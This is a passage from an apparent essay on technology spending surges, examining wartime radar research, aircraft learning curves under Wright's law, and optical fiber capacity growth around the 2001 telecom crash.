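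Still, the gain in performance survived, which is evidence against a reversion. The evidence also weighs somewhat against pull-forward. Isidor Rabi, who directed the laboratory's research, estimated in 1944 that five years of radar work had produced about twenty years' normal progress in areas such as antennas and microwave circuits. An MIT publication of 1946 claimed 25 years. These are insiders' guesses, and Rabi also thought that basic science had stalled meanwhile. But microwave engineering kept advancing after the war. The travelling-wave tube, which Rudolf Kompfner had invented in Britain during the war, went from a laboratory device to the transmitter of the Telstar communications satellite by 1962. If the laboratory had merely brought forward twenty years of progress, the field should have been close to a standstill until about 1960. The best description seems to be a level shift,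 with slower growth continuing from a much higher starting point.

### What carried the work on

Some of the persistence was deliberate. In 1944 Rabi worried that once the laboratory closed, only Bell Laboratories would still have the knowledge. Some colleagues objected to writing books while soldiers were dying, but about 250 of the staff stayed on after Japan's surrender to write and edit the Radiation Laboratory Series, which filled 28 volumes and more than 16,000 pages. McGraw-Hill had sold over 150,000 copies by 1951. Its contract limited its copyright to ten years. Preparing the series cost $495,024, less than half a percent of the total value of the laboratory's contracts.

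The Radiation Laboratory's scientists recorded the reasoning behind their designs, which was an inexpensive way to keep that knowledge from being lost. The Saturn V's builders, by contrast, left much of their know-how unwritten. The comparison is slightly unfair to the builders, because microwave theory is easier to put in a textbook than welding skill. Even so, an engineer who had never visited MIT could learn the subject from the laboratory's books.

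The laboratory had recruited from 69 universities, so when it closed, its physicists took microwave techniques to campuses across the country. MIT opened the Research Laboratory of Electronics in July 1946 to continue the basic research with military support.

Radar work also taught researchers how to make better semiconductors. A radar receiver has to convert the faint echo to a lower frequency before amplifying it, and ordinary vacuum tubes did this badly at a wavelength of 10 cm. Engineers instead used a crystal detector, a speck of silicon touched by a fine wire. To make reliable detectors, researchers at Purdue, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere learned to purify silicon and germanium and to add traces of other elements. Bell Laboratories drew on that experience when it built the first transistor, from germanium, in December 1947. The transistor might well have been invented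 without the radar work, but probably not that soon. Spending on the chips that developed from it also boomed in later decades.

Unlike the Saturn V, microwave electronics had a second kind of customer in telephone companies. During the war the British Army had used microwave beams to carry eight telephone conversations at once between trailers 40 to 80 km apart. In 1951 AT&T opened a chain of microwave towers across the United States for telephone calls and television. Telephone companies had networks to run, so they had reasons to pay for better microwave equipment whatever the Pentagon did.

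### Wartime contracts and later patents

The closest thing to a controlled test of the wartime spending is *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), which uses patents to study the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that funded the Radiation Laboratory. Between 1940 and 1945, OSRD signed more than 2,200 research contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. The Radiation Laboratory received 23% of OSRD's research spending.

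Their unit of study is a cluster, meaning one field of technology in one US county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster they calculated the OSRD rate, the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then estimated

$$\ln(\text{patents}_{ict}) = \sum_{t}\beta_t\,\ln(\text{OSRD rate}_{ic})\cdot \text{Year}_t + \alpha_{ic} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{ict}$$

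for county $i$, field $c$ and year $t$. The term $\alpha_{ic}$ removes permanent differences between clusters, and $\delta_t$ removes national ups and downs. What remains, $\beta_t$, shows how far heavily funded clusters had pulled away from lightly funded ones by year $t$, compared with the gap in 1930. The equation covers only clusters with at least one OSRD patent, because zero has no logarithm. A second version sorts clusters into four groups by OSRD rate and compares them with clusters that had no OSRD patents at all.

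Before 1940, the more and less heavily funded clusters grew in parallel. The more heavily funded ones jumped ahead during the war, fell back briefly, and then pulled away over the next two decades. A doubling of the OSRD rate was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. These percentages may be a little high because Gross and Sampat treat $\beta_t$ itself as the effect of a doubling in their tables. In an equation of this form, a coefficient of 0.30 implies an increase of 23%, since $2^{0.30}$ is 1.23. Gross and Sampat also estimate that the most heavily funded clusters had an advantage of 40 to 50% over clusters with no OSRD patents by 1970, and one version of the estimate gives 60%.

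Middlesex County was the most extreme case. Its number of communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to the pre-war level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level.

This comparison is limited evidence about the pace of progress. The effect appeared only in the 5% of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and mainly in electronics. Clusters with little OSRD funding declined after the war, so some of the divergence may reflect companies moving their research rather than doing more of it. To check for a national effect, Gross and Sampat compared patents granted in the United States with those granted in Britain and France. In the fields that OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting rose over 50% more than foreign patenting, relative to fields it had not funded. Relocation within the United States therefore probably does not explain the whole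 effect. But patent counts measure the amount of invention, and a field can produce many more patents without its products improving any faster.

### Did the surge really end?

Perhaps World War II research had no lasting effect of its own, and the Pentagon started a second surge in the same places during the Cold War. American military spending shot up after the Korean War began in 1950, and MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory soon afterwards to work on air defense. Patenting in Middlesex took off in the same few years.

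Gross and Sampat tested this by adding each cluster's postwar share of government-funded patents to the equation, and the results did not change. They also split the clusters by that share and found similar effects in the high and low groups. In the heavily funded clusters, patents without government funding grew about as fast as patents with it. Most of the growth came from inventors other than the wartime contractors, including companies that had moved in or had never patented before, as one would expect if a local industry had become self-sustaining.

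The second test is more convincing. The first controls for postwar funding, which may itself have resulted from the wartime contracts, and controlling for a consequence of the thing being studied can bias the estimate in either direction. Both tests share a bigger weakness, which is that they measure military funding by whether the government funded a patented invention. The military also influences research through its purchases. If a company used its own money to develop a radar component that it hoped to sell to the air force, its patent would count as private. Such sales were important in electronics, where defense and space customers were still buying most American integrated circuits in 1965. Gross and Sampat looked for effects of military purchasing and found little sign of them, but that check covered equipment orders during the war.

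Continued military spending probably doesn't explain all of the persistence, given how well the clusters with little government-funded research did, but it could easily explain a good part of it. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, and even at the Cold War peak the share was only a little over half that. Spending therefore fell from its wartime intensity, but never to anything like its 1930s level. Gross and Sampat discuss the limits of generalizing from the Second World War in separate work on OSRD as a model for other crises.

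The period for observing microwave electronics without a military boom is therefore short, from the end of 1945 to 1950. Patenting in Middlesex fell back to its pre-war level in those years. But the transistor and most of the Radiation Laboratory's books also appeared then, so when the military and the telephone companies wanted more microwave equipment, engineers could start from where the wartime laboratory had stopped.

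## Wartime aircraft production and Wright's law

Most wartime aircraft spending went into building a limited number of designs in large quantities, whereas the Radiation Laboratory had mainly developed new designs. In 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, which leading economists thought was beyond the country's capacity. American factories built about twice that many in 1944, as Ilzetzki (2023) recounts in *Learning by Necessity*, and spending on aircraft peaked at 10% of the size of the pre-war economy.

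The identity for scale metrics does not settle whether spending on a technology also increases how much each dollar buys. Aircraft factories are a good test case because an engineer in that industry had already noticed that aircraft got cheaper as a factory made more of them.

### Wright's finding

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of each aircraft against its place in the production sequence. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

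$$c = c_1 Z^{-b},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a unit, $c_1$ is the cost of the first one and $Z$ is the number produced so far. Each doubling of $Z$ multiplies cost by $2^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.32, this is 0.80, so the learning rate is 20%. The hundredth aircraft then costs 23% as much as the first, and the thousandth 11%.

Wright had little data. *Learning by New Experiences* (Mishina, 1999) reports that one of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. Wright thought costs fell because workers became more proficient, design changes interrupted them less often, and better tooling let factories spread their setup costs and use less-skilled labour. Mishina points out that Adam Smith gave nearly the same reasons in 1776 for the efficiency of large workshops. So it was unclear from the start whether aircraft became cheaper because a factory had already made many of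 them or because it was making many at once.

### Experience and the calendar

Calendar time is an even harder thing to rule out. Cumulative production of most products grows roughly exponentially, as $Z_t = Z_0 e^{rt}$. Putting this into Wright's formula gives

$$c_t = c_1 Z_0^{-b}\, e^{-brt},$$

so cost falls at the constant rate $br$. Somebody who had never heard of Wright would find the same trend by plotting the logarithm of cost against the date. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. A good fit to Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that experience lowers costs, since a product that gets cheaper for unrelated reasons will fit the law too, as long as its production grows steadily.

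The forecasting record is similarly ambiguous. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared Wright's law with a plain time trend for 51 products. Moving through each product's history, they repeatedly fitted both rules to five successive yearly changes and checked the forecasts against later costs. The two rules did about equally well, even though the Wright's law forecasts used actual future production. An earlier comparison by Alberth, using different data and methods, found Wright's law far better.

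Lafond, Bailey and colleagues also show why the results are so close. If experience grows steadily, both rules have the same expected squared error for a forecast $\tau$ years ahead,

$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the yearly shocks and $m$ is the number of past changes used to fit the rule. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. With five past changes, the slope is responsible for two thirds of the expected squared error ten years out. Wright's law can do better than this if production has been erratic, because the effect of experience is then easier to estimate.

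Some costs follow neither rule. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reports that the cost of building an American coal plant, per kilowatt of capacity, fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990. Pollution controls caused at least part of the rise. Utilities were still gaining experience, but they were now building a more demanding kind of plant.

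The economist William Nordhaus further objected in 2014 that falling prices cause people to buy more. Suppose a product's cost falls by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to experience. Suppose also that demand would grow 5% a year at a constant price, and that each 1% cut in price adds another 1%. Production then grows about 10% a year while cost falls 5%. Fitting Wright's law to these figures gives a $b$ of 0.5, or a learning rate of 29%, when the true learning rate is zero.

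### The war as a natural experiment

Wartime data avoid much of this problem, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) argue in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*. American defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of events on the battlefield, and hardly at all because weapons had become cheaper. Price was one of twelve criteria for awarding contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three used by March 1942. Output also rose steeply and then fell, so experience tracked calendar time less closely than it does in peacetime.

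Ford began producing the M-20 armored car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September, had dropped sharply by the following spring, and never returned to its peak. The labour needed for each car kept falling anyway, and it forms a roughly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic axes. This counts against the idea that the savings came only from a high rate of output, though data from one vehicle can't separate the effect of experience from that of the passage of time.

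For that, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of data:

- 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, of which 124 were for aircraft, 5 for ships and 23 for Ford products, mostly vehicles
- early and late unit costs for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives
- contract price indices for the War Department and its branches, ten in all

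Their basic equation relates monthly changes in cost to changes in experience:

$$\Delta \log c_t = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta \log Z_t + \eta_t .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the monthly change regardless of production, and $\beta$ corresponds to $-b$ in Wright's formula. For the munitions costs, which have only two dates per product, they used an equivalent method. The table converts their coefficients into percentages. The contract figures use seven of the ten indices, leaving out the two totals and the Quartermaster Corps, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing at rising prices.

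| Data | $\beta$ | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Fall per year from time alone | Share of the decline due to time alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | −0.217 | 14% | 23% | 33% |
| Unit costs of munitions | −0.055 | 4% | 5% | 60% |
| Contract prices | −0.106 | 7% | 5% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore each account for about half of the decline. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. When the researchers left time out of the labour data and allowed each product its own starting level, they got a learning rate of 20%, the usual figure for Wright's law. Much of that 20% may be ordinary progress that happened to coincide with growing production.

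The labour data provide the most reliable estimate. For contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each series has its own time trend, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out the original figure. Other assumptions about how much factories had produced before the war can raise the share due to time to about 70% at most. The data also include no product-level figures for research spending.

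These shares would not apply to every surge, because they depend on how fast experience grows. In the labour data, measured experience grew about 20% a *month*. If it had grown 20% a year, the coefficients in the table imply that time would account for between 70 and 90% of the decline. But labour requirements do not normally fall by 23% a year on their own. "Time" in this equation covers everything that improved production generally, which may well include new machinery and research that the war itself paid for. Because the estimates separate a product's own experience from everything else, they probably understate the effect of the whole surge. However, when Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer added total war production to the equation, its effect was inconsistent and rarely significant.

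Ilzetzki has a more serious objection to wartime learning curves. The war determined how many bombers the country needed, but officials chose which plants would build them, and they favored plants they expected to deliver quickly. He finds that plants with large orders were often improving before the orders arrived. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer accept that this could matter for individual firms, but argue that officials had little room to choose when nearly every factory was working at full capacity.

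Ilzetzki addresses this by predicting each plant's orders from the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. If the air force wanted more fighters, fighter plants got more work whether or not they were efficient. An extra 1% of demand of this kind raised productivity in the average plant by about a third of a percent, after allowing for how intensively the plant used its equipment. The study covers only one industry, but it is the best evidence that wartime demand made factories more efficient.

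### How the factories improved

In Ilzetzki's data, the same increase in demand raised productivity over the following year by 60 to 100% more in plants that were already short of capacity than in other plants. Plants with idle machines could run them for longer, but those already working around the clock had to find better methods. Many moved from nearly handmade aircraft to production lines, sent work out to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity".

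Mishina describes a similar pattern at Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 heavy bomber. The five aircraft it delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316 hours, a cut of 89%. The government reduced the price it paid from $242,200 for the first mass-produced B-17 to $144,824 for the last.

Workers' growing skill explains little of this. Experienced craftsmen left for the armed forces or became supervisors, and Boeing replaced them with whoever was available. The plant employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944. Most of these women had done factory work for only a year or two when the plant set its records. Investment doesn't explain much either, since 96% of the wartime additions to the plant were in place by the end of 1942. Boeing had designed the plant for 75 bombers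 a month, and in March 1944 it delivered 362.

It did so mainly by getting aircraft through the building faster. The average time an aircraft spent in production fell from about a month and a half in late 1942 to half a month in 1944. Managers divided the work into smaller subassemblies, so that more people could work on one aircraft without getting in each other's way. They also tracked parts more closely, and better templates and procedures meant fewer parts had to be reworked to fit.

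Mishina concludes that the plant learned when it had to produce at a higher rate than ever before, and that repetition at a rate it had already mastered taught it little. If $X$ is current monthly output and $M$ is the highest monthly output so far, his estimate for labour hours per aircraft, at a fixed amount of capital per worker, is roughly

$$h \propto X^{-0.27} M^{-0.52}.$$

Doubling record output cuts hours by 30%. Halving output from its peak raises hours by 20%, because current output ($X$) falls while record output ($M$) stays the same. Once the equation includes $M$, cumulative output has no clear effect on hours.

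When a surge ends and output levels off, a factory's costs keep falling under Wright's law, though more and more slowly. Under Mishina's formula, the factory stops improving as soon as output levels off, and it becomes less efficient if output falls. The 100 bombers Boeing delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each, 39% more than in August. Mishina estimates that lower output accounts for most of that rise.

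But one plant over 40 months is weak evidence for a general law. Boeing was also converting the plant to build the larger B-29 in 1944, which must have disrupted work, as Mishina acknowledges. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found no such general halt in their much larger collection, and Ford's armored car is a counterexample. Mishina's account seems right about where the B-17 savings came from, but Wright's law probably better predicts what happens across many products when output falls.

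Shipyards complicate the story further. American yards built thousands of Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, and economists long used them as a textbook example of learning by doing. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards. He found that the yard had bought a great deal of equipment and let quality slip, as measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. These changes, along with new methods and fuller use of capacity, accounted for virtually all of the rise in output per worker. His 2001 version was more moderate, attributing most of the rise to additional capital.

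If Thompson is right, the money made ships quicker to build, but much of the gain came from buying cranes and welding equipment. That gain lasts until the equipment wears out, and spending the same amount again on more equipment would bring a smaller gain. His finding does not easily apply to aircraft, because Boeing's labour hours kept falling long after the new equipment had arrived, and Ilzetzki's productivity measure accounts for capital.

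### Cheaper aircraft and faster aircraft

Mass production favored stable designs. Mishina notes that the B-17's cruising speed and altitude rose steadily up to the B-17D and then stopped rising. After that, Boeing added guns and armor in response to requests from the front. To get better performance, the air force needed a new aircraft, the B-29. According to Vincent (2026), who writes for an association devoted to one of the groups that flew it, the B-29 could fly farther and higher and carry more bombs than any other bomber.

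Top speed is a rougher measure of technical progress, but records of it go back a long way. The official world speed record rose from 429 km/h at the end of 1923 to 755 km/h in April 1939, or 3.7% a year. The next official record, set by a British Gloster Meteor in November 1945, was 976 km/h, which works out to about 4% a year over the war, hardly any faster than before. However, official records leave out secret flights. A German rocket plane passed 1,000 km/h in 1941, though few aircraft could make practical use of such an engine.

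The Meteor was a jet, and jets were the war's main contribution to aircraft speed. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so piston-engined fighters were nearing a limit at a little over 700 km/h. Jets have no propeller, so they don't face that limit. Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in Britain in 1930 and first ran one in 1937, and a German jet aircraft flew in August 1939, a few days before the war began. As with the magnetron, the essential invention came before the large-scale spending. Wartime budgets then brought jets into squadrons by the summer of 1944, probably years earlier than in peacetime.

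The speed record kept rising after 1945, reaching 1,822 km/h in 1956, growth of about 6% a year since the Meteor's flight. There was clearly no reversion. A new kind of engine probably gave designers several decades of room to improve, and governments paid them to use it. The Cold War began almost immediately, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all spent heavily on faster military jets, which makes it hard to attribute the growth to a rate change caused by the war. The record has also stood at about 3,530 km/h since 1976, so the growth did not continue indefinitely.

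### When the orders stop

Suppose that Wright's law is exactly true, with $b$ at 0.32, and that a factory's cumulative output normally grows 20% a year. Its costs then fall by 5.7% a year. A sudden surge of orders doubles cumulative output once, after which yearly production goes back to what it would have been anyway. Measuring cumulative output in units of its pre-surge level, the factory has $1.2^t + 1$ units of experience after $t$ years, compared with $1.2^t$ without the surge. The ratio of its cost to what it would have been is therefore

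$$\left(1 + 1.2^{-t}\right)^{-0.32}.$$

| Years after the surge | Cost without the surge | Cost with the surge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| 2 | 89 | 75 | 16% |
| 5 | 75 | 67 | 10% |
| 10 | 56 | 53 | 5% |
| 20 | 31 | 31 | 1% |

In this example, the surge puts the factory 3.8 years ahead of its old cost trend, but ten years later it is only about ten months ahead. No experience is lost. The lead shrinks because the extra experience becomes a shrinking share of the total. In the year after the surge, cost falls by 3% instead of 5.7%. This is pull-forward, and it happens even though Wright's law holds throughout. With the lower coefficient from the wartime labour data, the advantage starts at 14% and falls to 3% after ten years.

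If yearly output stays at twice its old path, cumulative output does too, and the factory keeps its 20% cost advantage indefinitely. This level shift lasts only if buyers keep buying twice as much as they otherwise would have. For cost to keep falling at a faster rate, output must grow faster permanently. If cumulative output grew 40% a year instead of 20%, cost would fall by about 10% a year. If yearly output stays flat, each doubling of cumulative output takes about twice as long as the one before, so cost falls more and more slowly.

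Knowledge gained in production can also be lost. Argote, Beckman and Epple, whose results Mishina reports, fitted the Liberty ship data with a curve that gives old experience less weight than recent experience. They estimated that only 3.2% of a yard's knowledge survived a year later, which means a loss of about a quarter every month. At constant output, a yard's useful experience would then settle at about four months' production. Costs would stop falling soon after output levelled off and would rise when output fell, which is close to what Mishina found at Boeing. The rate seems too high to be literally true. Mishina asks how an organisation could forget so much so quickly, given that Argote, Beckman and Epple also found that labour turnover had little to do with it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that allowing for forgetting improved the fit to their own data only slightly.

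Knowledge can stay in a plant even when its workers change. At one car factory, defects per car fell by more than 80% in the first eight weeks, according to the business school Chicago Booth's report on research by Levitt, List and Syverson. A second shift began about then, and its new workers did not have the same initial period of high defects. They had watched the first shift for a week and were using a production process it had already debugged.

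Stopping production is more damaging than changing the workforce. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) describes how labour hours jump when work resumes after a halt, then fall quickly toward the old curve. Aircraft makers saw this so often that they called the bump a "scallop". The loss is therefore mostly temporary if the line restarts, but the Saturn V line never did. Introducing a new model is worse, because the curve practically starts again, with labour hours close to those of the previous model's first unit.

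Most of the savings on particular wartime aircraft probably didn't carry over to later designs. Boeing delivered its last B-17 in April 1945, and its managers' knowledge of the bomber's subassemblies was of limited use for a jet. The labour and cost records stop that year, so they don't show how much wartime experience reduced the cost of building the next generation.

Some evidence suggests that the plants had gained something more general. Ilzetzki found that plants that had produced a lot during the war patented more in the following decade, but only if they had been short of capacity.

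## Optical fiber before and after the telecom crash of 2001

Makers of fiber-optic equipment lost their orders in 2001 because telephone and internet companies had already bought far more than their customers could use, whereas aircraft factories had lost theirs in 1945 because the war had ended. During the boom, the amount of data that one fiber could carry roughly doubled every year. Over the next decade, it grew by about 25% a year. Engineers had just used up the easiest way to increase a fiber's capacity, so the crash may not be the only reason for the slowdown.

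### How one fiber carries more data

An optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that guides infrared light. In the simplest system, a laser turns on for a 1 and off for a 0, and a detector at the far end reads the flashes. In the best modern glass, half the light is still left after 20 km.

One way to send more data through a fiber is to flash the light faster. Commercial systems went from 45 megabits per second (Mb/s) in 1977 to 2.5 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in 1991. But glass carries different wavelengths at slightly different speeds, so each pulse spreads out and eventually overlaps its neighbours. Doubling the bit rate halves the time between pulses and doubles the range of wavelengths in each one, so the signal can travel only a quarter as far. At 10 Gb/s, a signal can go about 60 km through standard fiber before engineers have to correct the spreading. At 40 Gb/s, it can go less than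 4 km.

Another way to increase a fiber's capacity is wavelength-division multiplexing (WDM), which sends several wavelengths down the same fiber, each carrying its own data, and separates them at the far end. Alferness explains in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990* that engineers thought of WDM early on, but it saved little money because each wavelength needed its own electronic repeater at every stop along the route. The optical amplifier, a length of fiber containing the element erbium, removed this obstacle. A second laser energizes the erbium, which then strengthens any light passing through. One amplifier every 50 to 100 km can boost all the wavelengths at once, whatever data they carry.

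The capacity of a fiber is therefore

$$C = N \times R = B \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of wavelengths and $R$ the bit rate on each. Equivalently, $B$ is the range of frequencies that the amplifiers can handle and $s$ is the number of bits per second sent in each hertz of that range. Standard erbium amplifiers work between 1,530 and 1,565 nanometres, known as the C-band, which is about 4.4 terahertz wide. If the wavelengths are 50 gigahertz apart, the C-band has room for 88.

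### The boom and the traffic myth

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. It links both to major changes in technology and regulation that made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

The most damaging forecast concerned internet traffic, which almost everyone believed was doubling about every 100 days, a 12.5-fold increase each year. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* traces the figure to a 1996 report by WorldCom, a telephone company that owned the largest internet backbone. The US telecommunications regulator soon repeated it.

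The claim that internet traffic doubled every three months had briefly been close to true. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated that traffic on US backbones rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, or nearly tenfold a year. Before and after those two years, it roughly doubled each year. By December 2000 it had reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month. If traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, every American internet user would by then have been receiving about 5 Mb/s around the clock, when most people still connected over a telephone line.

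Few people had carefully checked how fast internet traffic was growing. When AT&T was a monopoly, it published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve new construction, but once carriers had to compete, they kept such figures secret. Odlyzko reported in early 1998 that AT&T's internet traffic had only doubled during 1997, but few people noticed.

Even reports based on real measurements could exaggerate traffic growth. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States, and a press release reported that use in the afternoons had quickly risen to nearly fill it. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had grown by less than a third.

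Telephone companies had meanwhile been buying equipment rapidly. AT&T installed its first WDM system, with eight wavelengths, in March 1996 and had more than 1,200 systems by the end of 1998, according to Dunay's *Demand for DWDM components keeps rising*. Attendance at the industry's main conference, a cruder gauge of the boom but one that covers the whole cycle, rose from roughly 6,500 in 1996 to 37,806 in 2001 and fell to 15,023 in 2003.

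Much of the money was borrowed. Hecht reports that a speaker in March 2001 was already worried about some $250 billion in dubious loans for laying new fiber. Noam (2006) puts the worldwide telecom industry's total debt at over $1 trillion. He writes that after the boom ended, capital investment fell by half, research and development "withered", and the industry did not stabilise until 2004. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12 billion in debt. WorldCom followed that summer, after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion.

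The US had far more long-distance fiber than its traffic required. In 2000 the best WDM equipment could put 160 wavelengths of 2.5 Gb/s on one fiber, or 400 Gb/s. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates for all US long-distance traffic at the end of that year, including telephone calls, work out to an average of 245 to 305 Gb/s. Networks needed more than one fiber because they had to reach many cities and keep spare capacity for busy hours, but cables often contained hundreds of fibers.

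WDM helped create both the boom and this glut. Lightwave's *Success grows hand-in-hand with irony* points out that adding a wavelength to a working system cost a fraction of what it took to equip another fiber, so a company could lay a large cable, use a few of its fibers and leave the rest dark. That was often sensible, since digging the trench is expensive and the glass is cheap. But the new technology also reduced demand for the fiber that companies were borrowing to lay.

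### Capacity per fiber

Capacity per fiber is more like an efficiency metric than a scale metric, because laying more cable does not raise it. But it does not account for price, and an operator can raise it by buying better equipment for the ends of the fiber.

The systems below are among the largest on sale at each date. The figures for 1977, 1986 and 2016 come from a review by Winzer, then at Bell Labs. The 2000 figure combines the channel count and bit rate in Laser Focus World's *DWDM to permeate networks from access to ultralong-haul*. The 2013 figure comes from Winzer's 2015 article in Optics & Photonics News.

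| Year | Commercial system | Capacity per fiber, Gb/s | Growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | One wavelength | 0.045 | |
| 1986 | Two wavelengths | 3.4 | 62% |
| 1996 | 8 wavelengths at 2.5 Gb/s | 20 | 19% |
| 2000 | 160 wavelengths at 2.5 Gb/s | 400 | 111% |
| 2009 | 80 wavelengths at 40 Gb/s | 3,200 | 26% |
| 2013 | 100 wavelengths at 200 Gb/s | 20,000 | 58% |
| 2016 | Two amplifier bands | 70,000 | 52% |

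These growth rates are rough, because the systems were designed for different distances and a single product can change a rate substantially. For example, Lucent was planning a 320-wavelength system for 2001, and starting from that system, at 800 Gb/s, lowers the estimated growth to 2009 to 19% a year. But growth clearly slowed. According to Winzer's review, commercial capacity doubled every year for about five years during the boom. *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (Essiambre and Tkach, 2012) reports that capacity rose 10,000-fold over three decades but only tenfold in the last of them, which is 41% a year for the first twenty years and 26% for the next ten.

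The equipment maker Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* describes growth of more than a hundredfold in two decades as 40% a year. But a hundredfold increase in twenty years is about 26% a year, and growth of 40% a year would have produced a more than 800-fold increase.

Growth in laboratory records slowed even more sharply. Researchers first sent 1 terabit per second (1 Tb/s, or 1,000 Gb/s) through a fiber in 1996. They passed 10 Tb/s in 2001 and had reached about 25 Tb/s by 2009, so the record grew by roughly 60% a year before the crash and 12% a year after it. Distances had also been increasing before the crash. The best of the 1996 experiments covered 150 km, while in 2001 Alcatel sent 3 Tb/s over 7,380 km, enough to cross the Atlantic. Capacity multiplied by distance thus rose almost 150-fold in five years.

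The crash may have contributed to the laboratory slowdown, even though researchers can set records without customers. Their work depends on budgets, and most of the leading groups belonged to companies that were laying off staff.

### Why growth slowed

Spending is a plausible cause because there was little reason to buy better equipment. *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond* (Tkach, 2010) reports that interest and investment in long-distance transmission had declined since the market collapsed. It attributes the decline largely to the capacity of wavelength-division multiplexing, since each system installed early in the decade could carry about as much as the entire network's traffic. By 2010, those systems were filling up.

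During the boom, engineers raised fiber capacity mostly by spacing wavelengths more closely, which let them go from eight to 160. Halving the gap doubles the number that fit, so capacity can grow quickly this way, but a band 4.4 terahertz wide can hold only a limited number. By about 2001, further gains had to come from amplifiers that covered a wider band or from sending more bits per hertz, and both were harder.

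People often mention another technical obstacle, Shannon's limit, but it came into play later. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that noise limits the rate at which any channel can carry data without errors. For light, which can carry separate signals in its two polarizations (the directions in which the wave vibrates), the limit is approximately

$$C = 2B\log_2(1 + \text{SNR}),$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Capacity grows only with the logarithm of this ratio, so once the signal is strong, doubling capacity means squaring the ratio. In Winzer's example, it would have to go from about 300 to about 100,000. To get there with better glass alone, manufacturers would need a fiber that loses 300 times less light than today's best.

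Turning up the laser doesn't solve the problem either. Intense light slightly changes how fast the glass carries it, so the signals distort themselves and one another. In a standard approximation, this distortion acts as extra noise that grows with the cube of the power $P$:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{P}{N_a + kP^3},$$

where $N_a$ is the noise from the amplifiers and $k$ depends on the fiber and the system. The ratio is highest when distortion is half as large as amplifier noise. Any more power makes it worse. Engineers call the resulting ceiling the nonlinear Shannon limit.

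Commercial systems were far below Shannon's limit in 2001. Winzer wrote in 2015 that no system could carry 75 Tb/s over 1,000 km, apparently assuming the C-band alone. The limit is therefore below 75 Tb/s, but systems at the time of the crash carried about 1 Tb/s or less, so their capacity could still grow by a factor of roughly 20 to 50. A band crowded with wavelengths can explain why growth slowed then, but Shannon's limit cannot.

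### What coherent detection showed

An ordinary detector measures only light's brightness. A coherent receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser, which lets it measure phase and polarization as well. One wavelength can then carry four streams of data. For a 100 Gb/s signal, each stream runs at only about 30 Gb/s, including error-correction bits, a rate the electronics can handle much more easily. A chip can also undo most of the pulse spreading by calculation.

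Researchers studied coherent detection intensively in the 1980s because it could pick up very weak signals. They gave it up when optical amplifiers offered a simpler way to deal with weak signals, and revived it in the 2000s, once digital chips could process the measurements fast enough. The table shows how much commercial equipment changed. The last column is the capacity of a C-band filled with the signals listed, calculated from the spacing between them.

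| Signal on each wavelength | Spacing | Approximate date | Bits per second per hertz | Full C-band, Tb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Gb/s | 200 GHz | 1996 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 10 Gb/s | 50 GHz | Standard in 2008 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 Gb/s, coherent | 50 GHz | 2009 | 2 | 9 |
| 200 Gb/s, coherent | 50 GHz | 2013 | 4 | 18 |
| 400 Gb/s, coherent | 75 GHz | In use by 2024 | 5.3 | 23 |
| 800 Gb/s, coherent | 150 GHz | In use by 2024 | 5.3 | 23 |

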